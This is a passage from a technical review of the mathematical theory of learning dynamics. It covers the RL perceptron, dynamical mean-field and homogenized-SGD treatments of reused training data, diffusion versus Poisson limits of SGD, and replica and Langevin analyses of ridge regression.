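The assumption of fixed features excludes most deep reinforcement learning. Two recent papers address related problems. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) takes a mean-field approach to convergence, and *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (2026) concerns features that change during training.

### The RL perceptron

*The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives a separate theory of how the policy itself improves. Its student is a perceptron that makes $T$ yes-or-no decisions in each episode. A teacher perceptron defines the right decisions, but the student never sees them. In the simplest version, the student receives a reward at the end of the episode only if all $T$ decisions were right. After a reward, the update strengthens the decisions the student just made. This rule is a simplified form of REINFORCE, a basic method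 for learning policies.

The inputs are independent Gaussians, so two order parameters suffice, the student's squared length and its overlap $R$ with the teacher. If the squared length per feature stays at 1, the equation for the overlap is

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=\frac{\eta_0}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(1-R^2)\,p^{T-1}-\frac{\eta_0^2}{2T}\,R\,p^{T},\qquad p=1-\frac{\arccos R}{\pi},$$

where $p$ is the probability of one right decision and $t$ counts episodes per feature. An untrained student has $p=1/2$. With $T=12$, only one episode in 4,096 earns a reward, so learning begins with a long plateau. When $p$ reaches 0.9, more than a quarter of the episodes earn one and progress is rapid. Simulations with 900 inputs followed the predicted curves.

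A constant step size also limits the final performance, as in TD learning. The student updates its weights after every reward, even when it has nothing left to correct, and the second term is the noise from these updates. For $T=8$ and $\eta_0=1$, the two terms balance when about 12% of decisions are wrong. Patel and colleagues derived the best step-size schedule, in which the step size shrinks as the student improves, and found that gradually lengthening the episodes also speeds up learning.

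Penalising failed episodes shortens the initial plateau, but a large penalty can create a second, worse stable solution that a randomly initialised student usually reaches. Rewarding episodes in which only some decisions are right also speeds up early learning but lowers final accuracy. The same trade-off appeared in a modified version of the video game *Bossfight*, where a policy network learned to dodge projectiles from 6,720 pixel values. Agents trained with one life learned more slowly than agents trained with four but eventually outperformed them. In *Pong*, stricter requirements also slowed learning, but the runs were too short to establish the effect on final accuracy.

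In this model, the agent's decisions do not affect which inputs come next. This removes the problem TD learning is meant to solve, which is predicting the later consequences of being in a state. In Bordelon and colleagues' theory, states have later consequences, but the agent does not learn to act on them. Each group cites the other's work and describes a combined theory as an open problem.

Later models of policy learning keep the same simplification. In *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyse an agent that must choose a number close to a target. If the reward falls off gradually with distance, the learning time grows only as the logarithm of the initial error. If the agent earns a reward only near the target, and its choice does not depend on any features, starting six target widths away instead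 of three makes learning about 100,000 times slower. Their equations follow the average update in the limit of small steps, so they omit the sampling noise that produces plateaus in TD learning.

Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, add two earlier stages to the RL perceptron. A linear network first learns features from unlabelled data. The student then trains on labelled decisions and finally learns from rewards. The labelled stage shortens the initial reward plateau, an effect they also observed when training the language model OLMo-2 1B on mathematics problems. The final error falls as $\delta^{-1/2}$, where $\delta$ is the number of unlabelled examples per input dimension. Because the learned features have unequal variances, the equations no longer close exactly and form an infinite hierarchy. The model reduces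 this hierarchy to four order parameters by approximating each higher-order matrix as a combination of two simpler ones. Its predictions closely match simulations.

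## Reused training data and the memory it creates

The theories so far, including those for TD learning and the RL perceptron, assume that training uses each example or episode once. In practice, most training goes through a fixed set of $P$ examples many times, and the weights come to depend on those examples.

Reused examples tend to have smaller residuals than fresh ones because SGD has already reduced their residuals, and later steps on other examples undo this reduction only gradually. With one example per batch and step size $\eta_0/N$, each step multiplies the residual on the example it uses by $1-\eta_0$, but changes the residual on any other example only by order $1/\sqrt N$. At $\eta_0=0.5$, the squared residual on the example just used falls to a quarter of its previous value.

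Equations for a few current averages do not close either, because each equation involves an average with a higher power of $\hat\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the training examples. Two models with the same training and test losses can therefore evolve differently. Suppose both losses are 1 for each model and there is no label noise. In the first model, all the error lies along eigenvectors of $\hat\Sigma$ with eigenvalue 1. In the second, half the squared error lies along eigenvectors with eigenvalue 2 and half along eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0, which are orthogonal to every training example. With small steps, the first model's test loss falls to zero, while the second's falls only to 0.5.

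### Residuals that are no longer Gaussian

In simulations of a perceptron with $N=10{,}000$ inputs, Coolen and Saad showed how far the old assumptions fail. They recorded the student's field on each training example, which is its weighted sum of the inputs before taking the sign. The fields of student and teacher are jointly Gaussian on new examples, but they were clearly not jointly Gaussian on a training set of $N/2$ examples after 50 updates per input. With $N/4$ examples, the student's fields were also far from Gaussian, and the shape of their distribution depended heavily on the learning rule.

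We can calculate the distribution of the fields for the Hebb rule, one of the two rules used. Each time the student sees an example, this rule multiplies the input vector by the right answer, divides by $N$, and adds the result to the weights. This moves the field on that example by 1 towards the right sign. After $10N$ updates on $N/4$ examples, the student has seen each example about 40 times, so its field has moved by about 40. The other examples add random noise with a standard deviation of about 20. The distribution therefore has two peaks, one for each answer, and the student gets fewer than 2% of the training examples wrong. It gets about 38% of new examples wrong, because their fields have not been shifted in this way.

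The other rule, AdaTron, changes the weights only after a mistake, by an amount proportional to the size of the field. At the paper's learning rate of 1, an update moves a field with the wrong sign exactly to zero, so the resulting distribution of fields looks quite different from two humps.

### Adding one feature and one example

To obtain closed equations, we can follow averages over pairs of times. The simplest case is gradient flow, here on the training loss. We measure time $t$ by adding up the step sizes, and write

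$$\frac{de}{dt}=-\frac{1}{\delta\sqrt N}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\Delta^\mu\psi^\mu,\qquad \Delta^\mu=\frac{e\cdot\psi^\mu}{\sqrt N}+\varepsilon^\mu ,$$

where $\delta=P/N$, the features are isotropic, and $\varepsilon^\mu$ is label noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The correlation and response functions of the weight errors are

$$C(t,t')=\frac1N\,e(t)\cdot e(t'),\qquad R(t,t')=\frac1N\sum_i\frac{\partial e_i(t)}{\partial h_i(t')} ,$$

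where $h_i$ is a small push added to $de_i/dt$. $C$ measures how alike the errors are at two times, and $R$ measures how much of a push at time $t'$ is left at time $t$. The residuals have their own functions $C_\Delta$ and $R_\Delta$, defined in the same way as averages over the $P$ examples, with the push added to the residual.

Bordelon and Pehlevan derive the equations by the cavity argument, in two steps. First, add one feature with weight error $e_0$. It shifts the residual on example $\mu$ by $\psi_0^\mu e_0/\sqrt N$. The shift is tiny, but it affects all $P$ examples. The other weights respond to it, which changes the residuals further, and these residuals determine how $e_0$ itself moves. Adding up the effects gives

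$$\frac{de_0}{dt}=u(t)-\int_0^tR_\Delta(t,s)\,e_0(s)\,ds,\qquad \langle u(t)u(t')\rangle=\frac1\delta\,C_\Delta(t,t').$$

The noise $u$ comes from the residuals as they would be without the new feature. These residuals are independent of the feature's values $\psi_0^\mu$, so $u$ is a sum of many independent terms and is Gaussian. The integral describes how $e_0$ is affected by the changes it caused earlier in the rest of the system.

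Next, add one example. Its residual $\Delta_0$ pushes all the weights slightly, and their response changes $\Delta_0$:

$$\Delta_0(t)=v(t)+\varepsilon_0-\frac1\delta\int_0^tR(t,s)\,\Delta_0(s)\,ds,\qquad \langle v(t)v(t')\rangle=C(t,t').$$

Here $v+\varepsilon_0$ is the residual the model would have on this example if it had never trained on it. The integral is how much training on the example reduces that residual.

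In a large system, the added feature and example behave like the rest. The two processes must therefore reproduce the functions $C$, $R$, $C_\Delta$ and $R_\Delta$ that appear in their own equations, which closes the theory. In this linear problem the residuals remain Gaussian, but they are smaller on training examples than on new ones. With a nonlinear loss, the term under the second integral is a nonlinear function of the residual, and the residuals are no longer Gaussian.

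### The Marchenko-Pastur law

For gradient flow, the response depends only on the time difference. Let $r(z)=\int_0^\infty e^{-zt}R(t)\,dt$ be its Laplace transform, and $r_\Delta(z)$ that of $R_\Delta$. Pushing the typical weight error in the first equation and the typical residual in the second gives

$$z\,r=1-r_\Delta\,r,\qquad r_\Delta=1-\frac{r\,r_\Delta}{\delta},\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad z\,r=1-\frac{r}{1+r/\delta}.$$

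This is a quadratic equation for $r$. But we can also solve the original dynamics in terms of $\hat\Sigma$. A push decays as $e^{-\hat\Sigma t}$, so

$$R(t)=\frac1N\,\mathrm{Tr}\,e^{-\hat\Sigma t}=\int\rho(\lambda)\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda,\qquad r(z)=\int\frac{\rho(\lambda)}{z+\lambda}\,d\lambda ,$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the eigenvalues of $\hat\Sigma$. We can read $\rho$ off from the imaginary part of $r$ just below the negative real axis. Solving the quadratic there gives the Marchenko-Pastur law,

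$$\rho(\lambda)=\frac{\delta\sqrt{(\lambda_+-\lambda)(\lambda-\lambda_-)}}{2\pi\lambda},\qquad \lambda_\pm=\Big(1\pm\frac1{\sqrt\delta}\Big)^2 ,$$

plus a fraction $1-\delta$ of eigenvalues at exactly zero when $\delta<1$. (Bordelon and Pehlevan's printed density lacks the factor $\delta$, without which the total is wrong. Nishiyama and Imaizumi print it correctly.) For four examples per feature, the formula for $\lambda_\pm$ gives the earlier range of 0.25 to 2.25.

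A push eventually decays at the rate $\lambda_-$ when $\delta>1$, but a fraction $1-\delta$ of it remains forever when $\delta<1$, because the examples then do not span weight space. Heimel and Coolen note that for linear learning rules this transition occurs at $\delta=1$ whether each step uses a single example or the whole training set.

The memory term slows learning. After a little algebra, the equation for a typical weight error becomes

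$$\frac{de}{dt}=u(t)-e(t)+\frac1\delta\int_0^tK(t-s)\,e(s)\,ds,\qquad K(t)=-\frac{dR}{dt}.$$

The kernel $K$ is positive, so past errors oppose the correction of the present error. An error in one weight shifts the residuals, and the other weights adjust to fit them. This leaves a smaller signal for correcting the original error.

Without label noise, the test loss at time $t$ is the initial loss times $R(2t)$. With two examples per feature, the test loss falls to 0.033 of its initial value by $t=5$, and the training loss falls to 0.006. With unlimited data, both would be below 0.0001. If we trained many models on separate data sets with two examples per feature and averaged their weights, the noise $u$ would average out, and the test loss would fall to $R(t)^2$ of its initial value, or about 0.010 at $t=5$. With half an example per feature, the training loss goes to zero but half of the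 initial test loss remains.

### Batches that are a fixed fraction of the data

SGD adds a second source of randomness, the choice of examples at each step. Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues include each example in the batch with a fixed probability $b$ (*Dynamical mean-field theory for stochastic gradient descent in Gaussian mixture classification*, 2020). Their equations resemble those above, but a random on-off variable $s(t)$ multiplies a typical example's effect on the weights. The noise and memory functions are averages over this variable as well.

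If SGD draws a new batch at every step, the random choices of batch average out as the steps become very small, leaving only gradient flow. To keep the effect of these choices in continuous time, Mignacco and colleagues study "persistent" SGD, in which an example that enters the batch stays for a random time with mean $\tau_sb/(1-b)$, where $\tau_s$ is a fixed time constant. They apply the theory to clouds of Gaussian points with two labels, including a three-cloud case whose loss can have many poor local minima. They find that a finite batch can lower the test error by reducing overfitting.

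Their derivation was heuristic. *Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods* (2022), by Gerbelot and colleagues, gave a proof for finite step sizes. But if batch size is proportional to the size of the data set, even a modest data set would have thousands of examples per batch, and batches in practice are often far smaller.

### Small batches in linear regression

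With small batches, one pass through the data takes many steps, and each step changes the weights very little. For least squares, Paquette, Paquette and colleagues (2022), in *Homogenization of SGD in high-dimensions*, replace SGD by a stochastic differential equation that they call homogenized SGD. For a batch of fixed size $B$ and step size $\eta_0/N$, let $\tau=\eta_0/B$. On the clock used above, where $n$ steps take time $\eta_0n/N$, their equation without weight decay is

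$$de=-\frac{1}{\delta\sqrt N}\sum_\mu\Delta^\mu\psi^\mu\,dt+\sqrt{\tau\,\hat L(t)\,\hat\Sigma}\;dW ,$$

where $\hat L$ is the training loss and $W$ is Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of adding independent Gaussian noise at each step. The actual noise at a step depends on the residual of the example drawn. Homogenized SGD replaces its square by the average over the training set, so all the weights interact through the single number $\hat L$.

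Paquette and colleagues proved that when $P$ and $N$ are large, any quadratic statistic, such as the test loss, is nearly the same for SGD and for this equation. The result holds even at large step sizes, whereas earlier comparisons with diffusion equations required the step size to go to zero. The theorem doesn't require $P$ and $N$ to be exactly proportional, but it does assume that no single training example stands out, which they express as bounds on the resolvent of the matrix of inner products between examples.

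The training loss then obeys a Volterra equation, as in one-pass training. For isotropic features, Nishiyama and Imaizumi write the equations for the training loss $\hat L$ and test loss $L$ as

$$\hat L(t)=\hat L_0(t)+\tau\int_0^tH_2(t-s)\hat L(s)\,ds,\qquad L(t)=L_0(t)+\tau\int_0^tH_1(t-s)\hat L(s)\,ds ,$$

with $H_k(t)=\int\rho(\lambda)\lambda^ke^{-2\lambda t}d\lambda$. The subscript 0 marks the losses under gradient flow. The training loss sets the size of the noise in both equations, because SGD now samples only training examples. In one-pass training, the test loss plays this role.

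The total of the kernel $\tau H_2$ over all times is $\tau/2$ for any training set size, so training is stable for $\tau<2$, the same condition as for fresh examples. But reuse changes the final losses. The following values are for label noise of variance 1.

| Examples per feature, $\delta$ | Final training loss, gradient flow | Final test loss, gradient flow | Final training loss, SGD with $\tau=1$ | Final test loss, SGD with $\tau=1$ |
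|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 2.08 |
| unlimited | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Sampling noise adds 0.5 to the test loss at $\delta=2$, compared with 1 when data is unlimited. With a small training set, the model fits part of the label noise, so the training residuals are smaller and produce smaller random steps. At $\delta=2$, the reduction in sampling noise does not make up for the loss added by overfitting.

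### Random draws as Poisson jumps

Homogenized SGD gives the right losses for linear regression but does not describe what happens to an individual example. When each step draws one example at random with replacement, the number of times SGD uses a given example in one epoch ($P$ steps) approaches a Poisson variable with mean 1. About 37% of examples never appear, 37% appear once and 26% appear more than once. Each appearance changes the residual on that example by a fraction that does not shrink as $N$ grows.

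Fan and Wang prove that these draws become a Poisson jump process in the limit of a large system. In least squares, the residual on a typical training example obeys

$$\Delta(t)=v(t)+\varepsilon-\tau\int_0^tR(t-s)\,\Delta(s^-)\,dz(s),$$

where $z$ counts the draws of this example, which arrive at rate $1/(\tau\delta)$, and $\Delta(s^-)$ is the residual just before a draw. Since $R(0)=1$, a draw at once removes a fraction $\tau$ of the residual. The effect then fades as updates on other examples change the weights. Averaging over the draws replaces $\tau\,dz$ by $ds/\delta$, which gives back the equation for gradient flow. For other losses, a nonlinear function of the residual replaces $\Delta(s^-)$.

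Poisson counts had appeared much earlier in the physics literature, in Heimel and Coolen's path-integral derivation for the perceptron. There, the number of times each example appears in a short interval is a Poisson variable, and training on the whole set at every step replaces this count with its mean. Single runs with 6,000 inputs agreed with their theory for training sets from $N/4$ to $4N$ examples. They kept time discrete to avoid technical difficulties with the integrals. Fan and Wang prove the continuous-time limit, and their theorem covers models with several outputs and a nonlinear loss.

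The theorem covers any batch size that grows more slowly than the training set. Apart from how time is measured, the step size and batch size affect the limit only through their ratio $\tau$. Simulations with batches of $P^{1/3}$ examples (20 for a training set of 8,000) closely matched those with single examples. Over any fixed number of epochs, the distributions of the weights and of the model's outputs on the training set approach those of the limiting processes. The features must be independent with equal variance, but they need not be Gaussian. The Poisson process arises because SGD draws each batch independently. Going through the examples in a fixed order would give different and usually more complicated equations.

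### When the diffusion approximation works

A common approximation replaces SGD by a diffusion process whose average change and noise covariance match those of the actual steps. Some authors call it the stochastic modified equation and others stochastic gradient flow, a name that Mignacco and colleagues use for persistent SGD. It keeps track of the separate residuals, so it is closer to SGD than homogenized SGD. In the limiting equation for one example, it replaces the jumps $\tau\,dz$ by

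$$\frac{ds}{\delta}+\sqrt{\frac\tau\delta}\,dW ,$$

which has the same mean and variance.

In least squares, the equation for $\Delta$ is linear in $\Delta$, and the next jump is independent of the residual just before it. The mean and covariance of the residuals therefore depend only on the mean and variance of the jumps. The residuals' mean and covariance in turn determine the noise and memory of a typical weight, so SGD and the diffusion give the same training loss, test loss and distribution of weights, even at large step sizes. The residuals on the training examples still have different distributions under SGD and the diffusion.

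The difference is clear at $\tau=1$, where each draw sets the residual to zero. If we consider only the direct effect of the draws, the mean squared residual falls at the rate $1/\delta$ in both SGD and the diffusion approximation. The mean fourth power also falls at the rate $1/\delta$ in SGD, but it rises at the rate $2/\delta$ in the diffusion approximation because the Gaussian noise makes a few residuals very large.

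Fan and Wang's simulations of linear regression, with 8,000 examples, 10,000 features and $\eta_0=0.8$, agree with this analysis. The training loss, the length of the weight vector and its overlap with the target were nearly the same for SGD and the diffusion. But the fraction of training examples with predictions between $-1$ and 1 differed between the two by the amount the theory predicted.

With a nonlinear loss or model, the gradient depends on more than the mean and variance of the residuals, so the differences affect the weights too. Fan and Wang tested two such models at $\eta_0=3$ with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. They trained each model with SGD and with the diffusion for four epochs, then continued both runs with gradient flow until convergence.

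When the model's output was the hyperbolic tangent of the weighted sum, the two runs separated during the first four epochs and came back together under gradient flow. They had apparently reached similar minima and fluctuated around them differently. When the output was the sine of the sum, the runs stayed apart. SGD ended with a larger overlap with the target weights and a shorter weight vector, so the choice of noise led to minima with different test performance. The equations predicted the curves in both cases. In further tests with the hyperbolic tangent, the diffusion was accurate at $\eta_0=0.5$ and became less accurate as the step size grew.

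Nishiyama and Imaizumi independently derived equivalent equations for the diffusion. They compared the equations with actual SGD for logistic regression, using 2,048 examples, 1,024 features and batches of 10, and found good agreement for both training and test error at several values of $\tau$. This agreement is consistent with Fan and Wang's results, since the loss in this problem has a single minimum and Nishiyama and Imaizumi expect the diffusion to be accurate only for small $\tau$. Their theorem holds for all times in linear regression, but only up to a finite time in nonlinear models with sampling noise. They also describe Fan and Wang's theorem as limited to bounded gradients, but its current version includes the squared loss.

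The equations for a nonlinear model have to be solved numerically. The procedure starts with a guess for the correlation and response functions, simulates many copies of the typical weight and residual, computes new functions from these copies, and repeats until the functions stop changing. The Poisson version is faster to simulate than the diffusion because each example has only a few jumps per epoch.

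### Recovering the online equations

When $\delta$ goes to infinity with the number of steps per feature fixed, the rate $1/(\tau\delta)$ at which each example is reused goes to zero. The integral in the equation for $\Delta$ then vanishes, and the residual becomes the Gaussian variable $v+\varepsilon$, as it is for a fresh example. The memory term in the equation for a typical weight also vanishes, along with the persistent noise due to the finite training set.

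The sampling noise remains. Over a short time $dt$, SGD makes about $PB\,dt/(\tau\delta B)=N\,dt/\tau$ draws. Each changes a given weight by $\tau\Delta\psi_i/\sqrt N$, so the variances add up to $\tau\langle\Delta^2\rangle dt$. A typical weight error therefore obeys

$$de=-e\,dt+\sqrt{\tau\,(C+\sigma^2)}\;dW,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \frac{dC}{dt}=-2C+\tau\,(C+\sigma^2).$$

When each batch has one example, $\tau=\eta_0$ and $t$ is $\eta_0$ times the number of examples per feature, so this is the online equation with label noise derived earlier. The same limit gives Saad and Solla's equations for nonlinear models. In Fan and Wang's simulations with 4,000 features, the curves approached the one-pass curve as $\delta$ rose from 0.5 to 20.

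Reusing data can also make a problem easier. Suppose the label is a nonlinear function of the teacher's weighted sum and is uncorrelated with that sum, but some higher power of the label, such as the label's cube, is correlated with it. A one-pass student with a single weight vector and no initial overlap with the teacher then learns nothing from any number of examples proportional to $N$. Fan and Wang show that with suitable nonlinear outputs, a student that reuses its examples begins to align with the teacher after any small fraction of an epoch. The first update on an example changes how its residual depends on the label, so when the example returns, the gradient contains higher powers of the label, which carry information about the teacher's direction.

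## Replica methods and their relation to the dynamics

When training reuses a fixed data set, we often want to know only where it ends. The replica method calculates this without following the path. It describes a probability distribution over trained weights, and time does not appear in it. The usual choice is the Gibbs distribution,

$$p(w)=\frac{e^{-\beta H(w)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\int dw\,e^{-\beta H(w)},$$

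where $H$ is the training objective and $1/\beta$ is the temperature. As the temperature goes to zero, the distribution concentrates on the minimum of $H$. Cui credits Gardner with the first calculations of this type for learning, on perceptrons, and reviews recent ones for autoencoders and attention layers.

Ridge regression is a good example because we can check the answer. It adds a penalty on large weights, the ridge, to the squared loss:

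$$H(w)=\frac{1}{2\delta}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}(\Delta^\mu)^2+\frac{\nu}{2}|w|^2,\qquad \Delta^\mu=\frac{e\cdot\psi^\mu}{\sqrt N}+\varepsilon^\mu .$$

The features are isotropic and Gaussian, $P=\delta N$, the label noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and the target weights satisfy $|w^*|^2=N$. The test loss $L$ below includes the label noise.

### Why we average a logarithm

Averages under the Gibbs distribution are derivatives of $\ln Z$. The mean of $H$, for example, is $-d\ln Z/d\beta$. To find these averages for a typical training set, we therefore average $\ln Z$ over training sets. The average of $Z$ is easier to calculate, but rare training sets can dominate it.

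Suppose that $\ln Z$ is Gaussian with mean 100 and variance 40. A typical training set has $\ln Z$ near 100, but the logarithm of the average of $Z$ is $100+40/2=120$. In a large system, the mean and the variance are both proportional to $N$, so the discrepancy does not become relatively smaller. (The dynamical generating function avoids this problem because its normalisation is always one.)

The replica identity replaces the logarithm with powers of $Z$:

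$$\langle\ln Z\rangle=\lim_{n\to0}\frac{\langle Z^n\rangle-1}{n}.$$

In the example, $\langle Z^n\rangle=\exp(100n+20n^2)$, and the limit gives 100, the correct value. For a whole number $n$, $Z^n$ is the normalisation of $n$ copies of the model, or replicas, that share one training set. We do the calculation for whole $n$, find a formula that makes sense for any $n$, and let $n$ go to zero.

### How the data couple the copies

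Before we average over the data, the copies are independent. But every copy sees the same examples, so their residuals on an example vary together from one training set to another. If copy $a$ has weight error $e_a$, the residuals $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n$ on one example are jointly Gaussian with covariances $Q_{ab}+\sigma^2$, where

$$Q_{ab}=\frac{e_a\cdot e_b}{N}.$$

These overlaps between copies are the order parameters. Averaging over one example gives

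$$\Big\langle e^{-\frac{\beta}{2\delta}\sum_a\Delta_a^2}\Big\rangle=\det\Big[I+\frac\beta\delta\big(Q+\sigma^2\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\big)\Big]^{-1/2},$$

with $\mathbf 1$ a vector of $n$ ones. The examples are independent, so the whole training set contributes the $P$th power of this factor. As in the dynamical calculation, we impose the definitions of the order parameters with delta functions and conjugate variables. The integral then splits into one factor for each weight, but each factor still contains products $e_ae_b$ that link different copies.

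### Replica symmetry and the saddle point

We make the replica-symmetric assumption that, at the saddle point, $Q_{aa}=C$ for every copy and $Q_{ab}=q$ for every pair of distinct copies. Here $C$ is the mean squared weight error of one draw from the Gibbs distribution, and $q$ measures the overlap between the weight errors of two independent draws that results from their shared data.

With equal conjugates $\hat q$ for all pairs, the products between copies combine into one square, and the Hubbard-Stratonovich identity separates them:

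$$\exp\Big[\frac{\hat q}{2}\Big(\sum_a e_a\Big)^2\Big]=\mathbb E_z\prod_a e^{\sqrt{\hat q}\,z\,e_a}.$$

In the dynamics of online learning, the Gaussian variable represented fresh sampling noise at each step. In the replica calculation, each weight has a single Gaussian variable $z$, shared by all its copies, that represents the random influence of the training set on that weight. Once we fix $z$, the copies are independent, so their joint integral is the $n$th power of one integral and the limit $n\to0$ is easy to take.

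Let $V=\beta(C-q)$. At the saddle point, one weight error has variance $V/\beta$ within the Gibbs distribution and mean

$$V\Big[\nu w^*+\frac{z}{1+V/\delta}\sqrt{\frac{q+\sigma^2}{\delta}}\,\Big],\qquad\text{where}\qquad V=\frac{1}{\nu+\dfrac{1}{1+V/\delta}} .$$

The first part of the mean comes from the ridge, which shrinks the weights, and the second from the particular training set. The overlap $q$ must equal the mean square of this expression. At zero temperature $C=q$, and solving for $L=q+\sigma^2$ gives

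$$L=\frac{\sigma^2+\nu^2V^2}{1-(1-\nu V)^2/\delta}.$$

The calculation swaps the limits $N\to\infty$ and $n\to0$, extends a formula from whole numbers to zero, and assumes replica symmetry, all without proof. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (Li and Goldenfeld, 2026) derives the same formula from dynamical mean-field theory, which uses none of these steps. Replica symmetry is safe here because $H$ is quadratic with one minimum. If $H$ has many separate valleys, two copies may fall into the same valley or into different ones, and a single number $q$ may not describe their overlap.

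For a very small ridge, the test loss becomes

$$L=\frac{\sigma^2\delta}{\delta-1}\quad(\delta>1),\qquad L=(1-\delta)+\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\delta}\quad(\delta<1).$$

With $\sigma^2=1$, this gives a loss of 2 for two examples per feature and 2.5 for half an example per feature. The loss diverges at $\delta=1$, where the model has just enough weights to fit every noisy label exactly, but adding a ridge penalty removes the divergence.

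| Examples per feature, $\delta$ | $L$, ridge near zero | $L$, $\nu=0.01$ | $L$, best ridge ($\nu=1/\delta$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.46 | 1.78 |
| 1 | infinite | 5.57 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.93 | 1.41 |

A model that always predicts zero would have a loss of 2.

### Langevin training and the Gibbs distribution

Some training processes do end in the Gibbs distribution. Langevin training is gradient flow with added Gaussian noise that is equally strong in every direction and independent of the data:

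$$dw=-\nabla H\,dt+\sqrt{2/\beta}\;dW .$$

If Langevin dynamics runs long enough, its weights become a draw from the Gibbs distribution $e^{-\beta H}/Z$. *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (Kramp, Lindner and Helias, 2026) uses this process to put three kinds of learning into one theory. At zero temperature the process is gradient flow, with or without a ridge penalty. At a finite temperature it is noisy training, and its long-time limit is Bayesian inference, because the Gibbs distribution is then the posterior over the weights given the data, for a Gaussian prior on the weights and Gaussian label noise.

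For $\delta=\sigma^2=1$, the posterior is the Gibbs distribution with $\beta=\nu=1$. The replica equations give $q=0.618$ and $C=1.236$. Late in a long Langevin run, the test loss at any one moment is therefore 2.24. Averaging the predictions over a long period removes the thermal fluctuations and reduces the loss to 1.62.

Kramp and colleagues study features whose variances follow a power law. Each eigendirection has its own equation, but all the equations share one memory kernel, so directions that are learned slowly also delay learning in the others. When the variances are equal, the long-time average error reduces to $\nu V$ times the target weight, as in the replica calculation.

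The fluctuation-dissipation theorem relates the two calculations more closely. It states that in thermal equilibrium, the response to a small push is determined by how spontaneous fluctuations decay, $R(t)=-\beta\,dC(t)/dt$, where $C(t)$ is the correlation between weight errors a time $t$ apart. We can therefore predict the response without pushing the system, and if the relation fails, the system is not in equilibrium.

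Integrating the theorem over all times gives

$$\int_0^\infty R(t)\,dt=\beta\,[C(0)-C(\infty)] .$$

After a very long time, the weights are effectively a new draw from the Gibbs distribution for the same data, so $C(\infty)$, the correlation between the weights of one model at two distant times, equals the overlap $q$ between two copies of the model. The right-hand side is then $V$. The left-hand side is the total response $r(\nu)$, where $\nu$ is the ridge and $r(z)$ is the function derived earlier from the dynamical theory of gradient flow. This $r(\nu)$ satisfies the same equation as $V$.

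### Stopping before equilibrium

The replica result describes the end of training, but the best model may occur earlier. With two examples per feature, unit label noise and no ridge penalty, gradient flow from zero weights reaches its lowest test loss, 1.42, at about $t=1.2$. The loss then rises to the replica value of 2 as the model fits the noise. The best ridge penalty gives a test loss of 1.41, so a static calculation can nearly reproduce the early-stopping loss here, but only if the penalty is added to the training objective.

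Kramp and colleagues found a similar rise in test loss when training with noise-free labels. In simulations with 100 examples and 100 features, the test loss under strong Langevin noise first fell and then rose well above its minimum. The average error kept shrinking, but thermal noise accumulated in the weights, especially along low-variance directions. A stronger ridge penalty limited the late rise but barely changed the time or height of the minimum.

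Near $\delta=1$, training may not converge in any practical time. Li and Goldenfeld show that the convergence time grows as $1/(1-1/\delta)^2$. At exactly $\delta=1$ without a ridge, their late-time formula gives a test loss of about $0.66\,\sigma^2\sqrt t$ under gradient flow. For unit noise, the loss at $t=100$ is therefore about 7, while the replica calculation gives an infinite loss.

### Noise from SGD is not thermal

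SGD with a constant step size also fluctuates around the minimum, so it is tempting to assign it a temperature. The example from the previous section shows why this fails. For $\delta=2$, unit label noise and step size $\tau=1$, SGD settles at a training loss of 1 and a test loss of 2.5. Langevin training without a ridge settles at

$$\hat L=0.5+\frac1\beta,\qquad L=2+\frac2\beta .$$

No single temperature matches both the training loss and the test loss. If we choose $\beta=2$ to match the training loss, we predict a test loss of 3. If we choose $\beta=4$ to match the test loss, we predict a training loss of 0.75.

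SGD's sampling noise is strongest along the high-variance directions of the training set. Thermal noise has the same strength in every direction, so it moves the weights much further along low-variance directions, where the gradient hardly pulls them back. To match SGD along an eigenvector of $\hat\Sigma$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the temperature would have to be $\tau\hat L\lambda/2$. In this example, this temperature varies by a factor of 34 between the directions of lowest and highest variance.

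Li and Goldenfeld study a limit in which this effect disappears. Every step includes each example with probability $\gamma$, and the learning rate goes to zero, so the random choices average out. They find that the fluctuation-dissipation theorem holds for $\delta>1$ and fails for $\delta<1$. With fewer examples than features, a fraction $1-\delta$ of any push remains forever, so the total response is infinite and the weights always depend on their initial values. Without a ridge, the Gibbs distribution does not exist, because $H$ is flat along the directions orthogonal to every example.

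The final loss for $\delta<1$ therefore depends on the initial mean squared weight error $C_0$:

$$L=(1-\delta)\,C_0+\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\delta}.$$

Starting from zero weights gives the small-ridge replica result, 2.5 at $\delta=0.5$ and $\sigma^2=1$, while starting from random weights of unit variance gives 3. A convex objective therefore does not guarantee that the two methods agree. The minimum must also be unique, or the starting point must lead to the same minimum as a vanishing ridge.

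Li and Goldenfeld compare this permanent memory to the persistent current in a superconductor, whose response function has the same form, and argue that it explains why models with more weights than examples can generalise well. Their formula supports the narrower claim that such a model beats one that always predicts zero only if the signal is stronger than the noise and $\delta$ is small enough. As $\delta$ falls from 1 towards 0, the error from label noise shrinks, but the error retained from initialisation grows. When the signal and the noise have equal variance, the sum of these errors is never below 2, the loss from always predicting zero.

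They also report that random sampling improves the final error when there is a ridge, and they attribute this to noise moving the weights from sharp minima to flatter ones. But the ridge regression objective has only one minimum. In their update, $\gamma$ scales down the gradient from the data but not the ridge term, so the final loss is that of gradient flow with the larger ridge $\nu/\gamma$. The larger ridge is enough to explain the result, and it need not improve the error if the original ridge was already large.

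With a non-convex loss, the two methods can describe different minima. At low temperature, the Gibbs distribution favours the deepest minima, however hard they are to reach, whereas the minimum that training finds depends on the starting weights and the noise. In Fan and Wang's sine model, for example, SGD and its diffusion approximation ended at different minima.

### Replicas at every moment

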